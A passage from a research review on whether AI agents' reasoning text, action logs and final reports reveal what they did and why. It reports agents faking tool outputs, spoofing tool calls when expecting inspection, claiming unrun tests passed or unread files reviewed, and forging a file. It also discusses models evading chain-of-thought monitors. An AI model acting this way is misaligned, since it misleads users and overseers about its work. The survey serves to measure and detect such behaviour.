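In another experiment, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with reasoning text from another. The model gave the move belonging to the borrowed text a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the move belonging to the actual grid no more than 0.17. This held whether they borrowed the first tenth of the text, half of it or nearly all. Direct edits to the model's internal activity were far less effective, and the best redirected the choice in 20.8% of cases.

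Here the model had to choose immediately after the edit, so it could not recover from a bad sentence as GPT-4o could in Khanzadeh's runs. The results therefore show the text's immediate effect and may overstate its effect on a complete run. They also come from one model on one fixed map.

### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's choice formed by cutting the text at many points. Over the first tenth of the text, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among four moves. Over the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The move it rated most likely changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the text.

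The researchers found an explicit commitment to a move in 753 of the texts, and in all but one the preference had settled before that point. The median gap was 523 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reader who takes "so I should go left" as the moment of decision will therefore usually place it several hundred words too late, and much of the text just before that sentence may have had no part in the choice.

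Even so, the early part of the text may well have produced the preference. The preference counts as "settled" only in hindsight, because the favourite didn't change again in the text the model went on to write. The inserted sentences show that it could have changed.

A model may also fail to act on correct information. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said the way was blocked when they asked it separately.

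### The content of the text or its mere presence

Editing an agent's reasoning text can change its action either by removing a reason or by disrupting the text. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) separates these effects for an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The assistant should speak in only about 13% of cases, for instance when the group has accepted a wrong fact.

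Qwen3-8B can run with or without reasoning text. Without it, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning, those rates were 23.2% and 57.9%. Having this model write out its reasoning therefore changes when it speaks, as well as revealing how it decides.

Mendi and Bent then cut the reasoning off halfway, and 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model does when it has no reasoning. Much of the effect of cutting the text was therefore a return to that default, so the 27.7% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model relied on the missing half.

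Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than filler did, and this difference is the paper's estimate of what the content contributed. The effect is modest but far too large to be chance. The ALFWorld test had no comparison with filler, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect of removing the reasoning there came from losing its content. A wrong argument, which that test also used, is a different kind of edit.

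The decision also formed much later than in the grid world. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers to predict the decision from the model's internal activity. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, these classifiers did little better than one given only the conversation. At the end they were almost perfect, but by then the model may have already written its verdict, and the classifiers may have detected that. So there is probably no general rule about where the decisive part of a reasoning text lies.

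Training can entirely remove a model's dependence on reasoning. When Mendi and Bent trained the model to give its decision directly, it made better decisions than the version that reasoned, and a classifier could identify the decision from its internal activity before it had written anything. The trained model did considerably worse when they made it reason first. A developer who cares only about good decisions might reasonably choose the version that produces no reasoning text.

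The maze experiments described earlier are the extreme case of reasoning text that helps a model without meaning what it appears to mean. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) also reports results for a model trained on solutions alone, with no intermediate steps. It solved 10.0% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on. A model trained with proper search steps solved 79.9%, and one trained with steps from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%, although none of the steps it wrote were valid for the maze it was solving. Another pair of models, trained on a different training set, was tested on one unfamiliar type of maze. The model trained with proper steps solved 62.1%, and the one trained with unrelated steps solved 95.4%.

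Further training that rewarded correct answers, as developers do when they train reasoning models, didn't restore the meaning of the reasoning steps. In one model that had started with proper steps, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These experiments compared training methods and didn't edit the steps while a model was running. The unrelated steps may carry something useful in a form that nobody can read, or practice at writing long, regular output may help for some other reason. But the grid-world agent did respond to the content of an English sentence, so the content of an agent's text can matter. A better score isn't enough to show that it does, so researchers have to test for that effect.

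### How text can steer an action and leave out its causes

Suppose the intervention test shows that the aquarium agent's assumption of $30 helped produce the $140 total. Whatever led the model to assume $30 is then also a cause of that total, and the reasoning text leaves it out.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information in the prompt can reach the answer, one through the reasoning text and one that bypasses it. Changing the text can therefore change the answer even when the text omits other information from the prompt that affects the answer.

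An agent might compare two hotels by price and distance in its reasoning text, then book the cheaper one. If changing a price in that text changes the booking, the prices help cause the booking. But they don't fully explain it if a familiar brand name also influences the choice without appearing in the text.

An unmentioned influence can also affect the action by shaping the text, as the professor's opinion did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments. An intervention test starts from an existing text, so it can show how the text affects what follows but not what shaped the text. Testing for that requires changing the prompt, as the hint tests do. Good evidence that the text produces actions therefore gives little support to the separate premise that the text states the agent's reasons.

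### Tasks too hard to do without the text

According to one argument, both premises are true when a task is hard enough. A model can do only so much computation before it writes its next token. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. The answer then depends on information in the text, and somebody reading the text should be able to see what the model is doing.

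In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues pointed out that the well-known failures of reasoning text came from tasks the model could do without it, where the text could be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached. In their own experiments, the model needed the text, and monitoring it worked perfectly or nearly so. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that monitors reading the reasoning text very reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks, although the researchers didn't establish that the models needed the text to cheat.

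Even if the text must carry information, a reader may not be able to see the information that matters. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models hard classification problems, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They counted the text as necessary only if the model would have given the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. This rules out cases where the model already had its answer and wrote the reasoning afterwards.

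To measure the influence of one fact, they deleted the sentence that contained it and compared how often the model was right:

R = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

Suppose a model's diagnoses are right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. R is then 0.2, so the patient's sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. The true share may be higher, because knowing the patient's sex can also contribute to diagnoses the model would have got right without it. Reasoning text that reports important influences should therefore mention the patient's sex in at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses.

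For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex contributed to at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) to at least 24%. These figures cover only patients for whom deleting the relevant fact lowered the success rate by more than 8 percentage points. For those patients, the reasoning text was indispensable, but it almost never presented either fact as a factor.

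Bürger and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the model uses the text to work through the laboratory values and adds in the patient's sex at the last moment. They took texts that the model had written from prompts that omitted the patient's sex, found the point where the diagnosis had settled, added the missing fact to the prompt and made the model answer at once. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the text, presumably by affecting how the model reasoned about everything else.

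The argument from difficulty therefore needs a stronger condition than task difficulty. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will show in the text when the model has to spend a long, unbroken stretch of its computation mainly on it. They think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested cases of this kind, which would explain the near-perfect results. This remains a hypothesis, and the experiments by Bürger and colleagues used models of at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks. Their measure would also give a perfect score to a model that declared every fact influential.

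Even a long stretch of necessary computation may not be readable. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach a model to disguise it. Some models have considerable control over what they write, and some reasoning is illegible from the start. A model might also write about one thing while computing another.

The case that reasoning text produces the action is strongest for elaborate plans, which probably require a good deal of explicit reasoning, and weakest for a slight bias in an otherwise ordinary choice. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside investigators inferred why OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. They used about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text and checked them against messages the agents had sent one another. AI systems did most of the reading, and METR,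 which evaluates AI models, warns that these systems were often unreliable.

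## What action logs and final reports establish about what was done

METR's investigators could check the agents' reasoning text against messages that software had recorded. Researchers can check a final report against an action log in the same way, and in late 2026 several groups did so on a large scale. The log is usually true to what the agent did, provided that software keeps it properly, but the report often isn't.

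### Telling recorded results from imitations

A tool result is useful evidence because the model didn't write it, but a model can also write text that looks like a tool result. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday chores in simulated apps. In a task about returning Amazon purchases, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote text that looked like tool outputs, including return numbers, inside its own message and then reported success. The software's record of that run contained login and interface errors and no completed returns.

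Agents have also faked tool calls when they expected their transcripts to be checked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite an example from the hacking incident that METR investigated. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. A reader therefore has to know which lines the software recorded and which the agent wrote, a difference that may be lost when someone pastes a transcript into one long text file.

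### Kinds of misreport

A false report conflicts with the log. Smyth and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to vet 240 files of mathematical proofs. It opened one of them but told the user it had read all 240 in full.

A report is *unsupported* when the log contains no evidence for it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, describe a coding session that ended with the claim "All tests pass." The log contains twelve actions. Some read files, and every command the agent ran was a text search through the test files, so it never ran the tests. The log doesn't refute the claim, since the tests might still pass, but a reader who believed it because they assumed the agent had run the tests no longer has that reason.

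An *overstated* report is based on something real but claims more than it supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool. The agent tested the plugin's start-up in isolation, with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. It then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried the plugin immediately, and it hung.

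A report can be incomplete even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra, one of the models that Smyth and colleagues tested, had to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. It reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true. But compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the model had never opened 85 of the files. It missed a serious defect that the researchers had planted in one of those 85.

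Some of these are much easier to catch from a log than others. Anyone can count the proof files that Sonnet 5 opened, or search for a command that runs tests. The plugin claim is harder to catch because a reader has to understand that a stand-in isn't the real program. For the payments report, a reader has to notice that it has no mention of reading the files, and then take the trouble to count.

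### How often agents misreport their work

The most controlled figures come from Smyth and colleagues, who gave 12 models five review tasks with 100 to 519 files each. A program counted a file as opened if the model received even one line that appeared in no other file. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the model left at least one file unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the reports from those runs with lists of the opened and unopened files. It judged that 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't disclose the gap and 19.6% admitted it. It judged every report eight times, and all eight judgments agreed for 91.1% of the reports.

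These counts limit how much a claim of complete review can establish. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409 others. Even if they also made the claim in all 366, only 47% of the claims would be true (366 ÷ 775). The likelihood ratio, as defined earlier, is at most 1 ÷ 0.528, or about 1.9. In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

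The false claims often hid poor reviews. Agents that made them missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, at 76.8%. This is probably in part because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. Users therefore can't treat an admission as a sign of good work, but they do learn from it that the work is unfinished.

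In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring subagents rather than prohibiting them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But among the incomplete reviews, the share that claimed to be complete or concealed the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users would still have received fewer misleading reports overall, about 183 instead of 276.

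The researchers made these tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

Yang and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often reports on ordinary work contain false or unsupported claims. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the session's records, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one such claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%).

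To find out what agents get wrong, they also collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded the point. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed. The other claims misdescribed what the agent had observed, credited work to the wrong component or version, or gave faulty technical explanations.

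The 69.3% is a share of the misreports that users caught and agents admitted, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport. It may also exaggerate how common overstated success is among misreports, since a user who tries a broken feature will notice the failure, while a wrong explanation of a bug can go unchallenged for a long time.

A report that admits failure may be more credible than one that claims success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared 61 final reports with the work behind them. The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine contradicted reports were distributed at random among the 61, the chance that all nine would be among the 40 claiming completion would be about 1.6%.

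That is suggestive, though with only 21 admissions the true rate of contradiction among them could still be above 10%. Some of the difference may also arise because reports that admit failure make fewer claims that a record could contradict. In one of the nine cases, GPT-5.5 described improvements it had written, but the selection procedure had discarded the version containing them, and the delivered file was identical to the starting file.

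In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for users' accounts of agents handling delegated work badly. Of the 6,623 descriptions of failures it extracted, 679 (10.3%) concerned agents misreporting their own actions, and a further 11.5% concerned agents departing from an expected or agreed plan. Nobody checked these complaints against logs, and they exclude any misreports that users didn't notice.

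### Stated plans compared with actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used SWE-chat, but measured something different. They extracted the claims from each final message, matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and calculated

omission = 1 − (logged actions that some claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, an average of 90.6% of the actions in each session had no claim referring to them. This figure doesn't measure how many claims were false or how much important work the reports left out. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions leaves at least 55 of them, or about 93%, without a claim, however honest it is.

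The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference is real but too small for a short report to be much evidence of bad work. But short reports do limit what a reader can learn. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone scored 0.2 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

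For the plans, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified every planned step, logged action and reported claim as one of six broad types, such as reading, writing or running a command. They then measured how far the agent had departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of planned steps

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of step types that appears in the same order in both the plan and the actions taken. If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits, the LCS is 2 and the divergence is one third. Divergence averaged 0.357 over 2,646 sessions. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of their planned steps.

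Both figures are rough. An agent that plans to edit one file but edits another counts as following its plan, because both actions are classed as writing. On the other hand, a language model extracted the plans, and when the researchers checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand, 33 weren't in the text.

Departing from the plan doesn't seem to be a bad sign. It was not associated with whether a developer later had to correct the work (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is unsurprising, since an agent often writes its plan before it has read the code.

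When agents had followed their plans, the sequence of actions in the report tended to fit the log better than it fit the plan. The further they had departed from their plans, the more the report resembled the plan instead (a rank correlation of 0.55). This is worrying because we would expect it if agents sometimes report planned steps as finished. But the measure is coarse, since it relies on four claims sorted into six types, and it can't show that any particular report did this.

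### Why the rates are not comparable

| Study | What the rate counts | Out of | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a complete review | 774 incomplete reviews | A program and Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with a false or unsupported claim | 435 sampled reports | Two researchers | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claims overstating success | 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong | Two researchers | 69.3% |
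| Wang and colleagues | Reports that the record contradicts | 61 final reports | AI labels, reviewed by researchers | 14.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Runs with a misleading report | Runs with a clear verdict, by model | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% to 24.8% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints of misreported actions | 6,623 descriptions of failures | Users, sorted by GPT-5.1 | 10.3% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that no claim refers to | All actions in a session, averaged | Matching rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% |

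The rates cannot be ranked, if only because their denominators differ. Smyth and colleagues count only runs in which the agent had something it could hide. Dividing by all runs would lower their figure from 52.8% to 35.9%.

Standards of proof also differ. Wang and colleagues fault a report only if the record contradicts it, while Yang and colleagues also fault claims that go further than the record supports. Even applying this broader standard takes judgement. One agent reported, without checking, that an installation command had created a certain file. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates one, but an automated checker with a stricter rule rejected it.

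Some models used as judges are also unreliable. In addition to studying omission, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the log supported each claim, and it found 35.3% unsupported. A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts and accepted only 36% of those claims, while the model had accepted 67%. Because of this disagreement, the researchers drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure.

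A model's record on one test may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5 produced no misleading reports in 472 runs of AgentDecept, but in the file reviews it falsely claimed that the work was complete in 59% of its incomplete runs. The tasks in AgentDecept are shorter, and something usually interferes with them, such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. The file reviews are long and tedious, have no such interference, and go wrong only if the agent stops reading.

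### Deceit or an unchecked belief

A misreport is deceit only if the agent has information that its claim is false and makes the claim in order to mislead. An agent may instead report something it never checked, or write that a job is complete because such reports usually end that way.

Some false reports look very much like claims the model believed but hadn't checked. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the bad step in its correct form without marking the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the defective step had none. The model seems to have described the proof it expected to find. Subagents are another likely source of such errors. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

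Zhang and colleagues asked agents to return a cabinet and forward the email containing the return label to a friend. The label was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created its own text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. This second agent scored higher than the first for completing the task.

This case differs because the agent had already received the error. Zhang and colleagues treat a result as known to the agent only from the turn after a tool returned it, and they label a report as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact when it wrote the report. This is better evidence than a mismatch between report and log, but they say they judge behaviour, not intent. A model can have an error message in its context and still write a report that doesn't take it into account.

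A model's internal activity could, in principle, show what led it to write a false report. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect false reports from internal activity, and the best one separated false reports from honest ones well (0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But with a threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of innocent turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with false reports. More importantly, the activity came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read transcripts from Gemini agents, so the classifier can show that a transcript contains signs of falsification but not what led the original agent to write the report.

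Two simpler experiments would help distinguish unchecked beliefs from deceit. Researchers could show an agent its own log just before it reports. If the false claims disappeared, that would point to a failure to check. They could also vary whether the agent expects anyone to inspect the log. Deceit should become rarer when the agent expects inspection, while unchecked false beliefs should be equally common either way. The spoofed tool calls in METR's transcripts suggest that some agents respond to the prospect of inspection.

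Training could produce either kind of misreport. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet in the file reviews they claimed the review was complete or concealed the gap in 93.6% of incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues suspect that reports admitting a gap still earn lower ratings in training, but they didn't test this.

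### What a complete and accurate log leaves out

A log shows what an agent did, but usually not why. When Claude Opus 5 checked a payments service, it told the user it had read all 221 files but had left 46 unopened. The log can't show whether the agent had judged those files unimportant or simply stopped.

A log also doesn't list what the agent never looked for. Smyth and colleagues could identify the unopened files because they had a full list of files to compare with the log. No such list exists for web searches, so a reader has to think of a search to notice that it's missing.

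An agent may not have examined material that the log shows it received. In the file reviews, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when every relevant line had reached them. In the other 16.8% of cases, the report omitted the defect even though the log would show that the agent had received the evidence.

Tool results can also be wrong or misleading, in which case an accurate log preserves the error. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues ran a program that checks code for mistakes, but told it to display only lines containing the word "Checked". The program returned "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the program can print this line even when it has found problems. The output came from the program rather than the model, but the model's command had filtered out the lines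 that would have reported any problems.

A result can be correct but concern the wrong thing. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it applied to an older version without the fix. Wang and colleagues describe a product whose agent reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once. The evaluators' separate record of the workspace showed that the change had never been applied locally. They warn that an entry marked "completed" in the product's log doesn't prove that the work took effect.

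In the aquarium run, the log contains every price the calculation needs except the youth price, so the family can work out that the $140 saving depends on a figure from outside the log. The final report is therefore unsupported, and it is incomplete because it doesn't disclose that the agent guessed the youth price. The saving is also wrong by $20, but the family can't tell that from the log because it doesn't include the real price of $25.

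A test for false claims about actions would not flag this report, because it doesn't mention any actions. The report's omission score would be 1 whether the agent had found the youth price or made it up. If the agent had added that all the prices came from the aquarium's website, the log would contradict that claim.

The log doesn't show why the agent chose $30 or why it said nothing about that choice. It also doesn't show why the search for a youth price failed. The site may not publish one, the search tool may have been broken, or the page may call it "child admission". A search for that phrase might have found the $25 price, but the family can't tell from the log that the agent should have tried it.

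## How people judge answers shown with reasoning text

The last premise in the case for relying on an agent's record is that readers can use the record to tell sound behaviour from unsound. Much of the evidence on this concerns single answers rather than whole runs. A person sees a question, a model's answer and some reasoning text, and decides whether to accept the answer. Researchers can change the text but keep the question and answer the same, which makes it easier to isolate the text's effect.

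### Trust, reliance and discrimination

*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs." *Reliance* is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or acting on it. Someone in a hurry may rely on an answer they don't much trust. *Discrimination* is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, the ability the premise requires.

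Let H be the share of right answers that people accept, and F the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts every answer has an H and an F of 1, and someone who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both, so neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. H ÷ F is a likelihood ratio like the one that defines grounds, but here the evidence is the reader's verdict.

Palod and colleagues also measure *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

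false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust depends on the AI as well as the reader. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time has a false trust of 5%, even though they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Comparing readers by their false trust therefore makes sense only if the AI was wrong equally often for all of them.

### Exam problems that readers can't solve

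Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems, four that DeepSeek R1 had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. Participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgement of whether an answer was right.

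The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of that text by GPT-4o-mini. For the fourth group, DeepSeek V3 wrote an explanation after the fact in support of the answer. For the fifth, its explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | False trust |
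|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues also report precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (another name for H). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these give a second estimate of how often people accepted wrong ones:

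F = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For full reasoning text, this is 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 0.55. It is about 0.53 for the answer alone and 0.47 for arguments for and against. These figures differ from the rates in the table by about a percentage point, but the likelihood ratios are the same.

With the full reasoning text, people accepted right answers about 15 points more often than with the answer alone, and accepted wrong answers about as often as before. The researchers conclude that reasoning text is persuasive but not informative, because it makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right. This conclusion doesn't match their figures, since text that only persuaded would have raised acceptance of wrong answers too. It fits the one-sided argument better, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by 4.

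All four formats brought false trust below the level for the answer alone in Palod and colleagues' results, although they describe arguments for and against as the only format that did. Of the two formats with the highest likelihood ratios, reasoning text mainly led people to accept more right answers, while arguments for and against also led them to accept fewer wrong ones. Overall accuracy was about 60% with either. A reader who would be badly harmed by a wrong answer might reasonably prefer the arguments for and against.

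The significance tests are inconclusive for most of these comparisons. Palod and colleagues compared every condition with the two-sided arguments. Accuracy was lower with the answer alone (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032), and people accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided argument (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017). Accuracy with reasoning text was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the two-sided arguments (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93). People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with the answer alone and 46.9% with the two-sided arguments, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16). The accuracy advantage over the answer alone is also uncertain. In a simpler comparison, the same researchers estimated it at 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which includes zero.

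The study did not test the difference between showing reasoning text and showing the answer alone, which its main claim depends on. A rough calculation from its percentages puts the effect at 15 percentage points for right answers, give or take 13, and at zero for wrong answers, give or take 14. This calculation ignores the fact that each person judged several answers. The text may well have informed people, but the study is too small to rule out that it also persuaded them to accept many more wrong answers.

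### When readers find the text helpful

Another part of the same study gives better evidence for the worry about persuasion. After each verdict, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. Readers can calculate the acceptance rate for each reply from the published percentages.

| Format and reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
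|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text, helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Full reasoning text, not helpful | 53% | 22% |
| For and against, helpful | 73% | 45% |
| For and against, not helpful | 52% | 50% |

When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, and their verdicts had a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't find it helpful. Perhaps a clear and confident derivation made them less careful. But they were asked whether the text helped only after giving their verdict, so people who had rejected an answer may have called its reasoning unhelpful for that reason. Either way, finding the text helpful is a poor sign that the answer is right, since people reported it for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones.

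The two-sided arguments did better here, because people who found them helpful still rejected more than half of the wrong answers. But a model can produce objections to any answer, even a correct one. In one example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer was that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or forget a factor of a half, though R1 had done neither. Readers still have to work out whether an objection applies, which may be why people accepted fewer right answers with this format than with the reasoning text.

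With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, if the AI is right half the time, an answer that the reader accepts is right 58% of the time. Such a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is worth little when errors are uncommon. Suppose the AI is right nine times in ten and people still accept 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject 225 right ones and only 46 wrong ones. Their verdicts would be correct 721 times, whereas someone who accepted everything would be correct 900 times. This isn't a forecast, since people would presumably accept more answers as the AI improved.

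### Questions that readers can work out themselves

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied people who had a reasonable chance of finding the answer on their own. In this preregistered experiment, 559 people each answered ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had to consult an AI at least once per question but could ignore it. The AI answered five of the ten questions correctly.

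| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average minutes taken | 43 | 59 | 51 |

Anyone who copied every AI answer would have scored 5, so all three groups did better than that. The score depends on more than telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to pick the right one from the remaining options.

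The cleanest comparison is between people who saw only the answer and people who saw the summary, since both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust, and people who saw it took 16 minutes longer on average, but they scored no better. This is much better evidence than anything in the exam study that readers can like reasoning text without learning from it. But the evidence is about trust, and the researchers don't report how often each group adopted the AI's wrong answers.

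People who saw the full reasoning text got about 0.7 fewer questions right than those who saw only the answer. This difference can't be attributed entirely to the text, because the full-reasoning group also used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer. The model was different because GPT-5's full reasoning isn't public. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models had the same score, but the models may still differ in how they write and how they respond to follow-up questions.

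None of the formats made people better at judging their own performance. After each question, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, they were 6.5 points more confident when right than when wrong with the answer alone, 6.2 with the summary and 4.7 with the full text, and these gaps did not differ significantly. All three groups thought they had got about eight questions right. The full-text group overestimated its score the most, by 2.44 questions compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group, but nearly all of that difference arose because it got fewer questions right.

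In an earlier workshop paper with the same main title, Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026) suggested three ways full text might do harm. Reading it may use up effort people need to evaluate the answer, its fluency may give them a false sense of understanding, or it may anchor them to the model's conclusion. The later results count against the first explanation, because all three groups reported almost the same workload. The second has a little support, because participants who found the interaction more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, although this correlation could have other causes.

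A minority of participants in both groups said they had worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's (21% with the full text and 29% with the summary). In the full-text group, 35% said they had mostly taken the AI's answers and 31% had used its reasoning as a guide. In the summary group, the shares were 28% and 39%.

### Flawed steps and confident wording

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and a reader who notices the bad reasoning may misjudge the answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions, each with either a correct or a flawed rationale. In one example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer is no. The flawed rationale places Miami in California, then puts it on the Atlantic and concludes that it isn't on the West Coast.

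People accepted 94% of answers with correct rationales and 86% of answers with flawed ones, a fairly small difference. That may be sensible, since most adults know where Miami is. In that example, a reader who rejected the answer because of its flawed rationale would be rejecting a correct answer, even though they would be right to think the reasoning was bad. The study can't show whether people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it varied the rationale but not the answer.

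Sun and colleagues also added a sentence expressing certainty or doubt to some rationales. People accepted 96% of answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed doubt. The researchers added these sentences without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so the sentences were not evidence of its quality. Yet acceptance differed by 12 points between certainty and doubt, more than the 8-point difference between correct and flawed reasoning.

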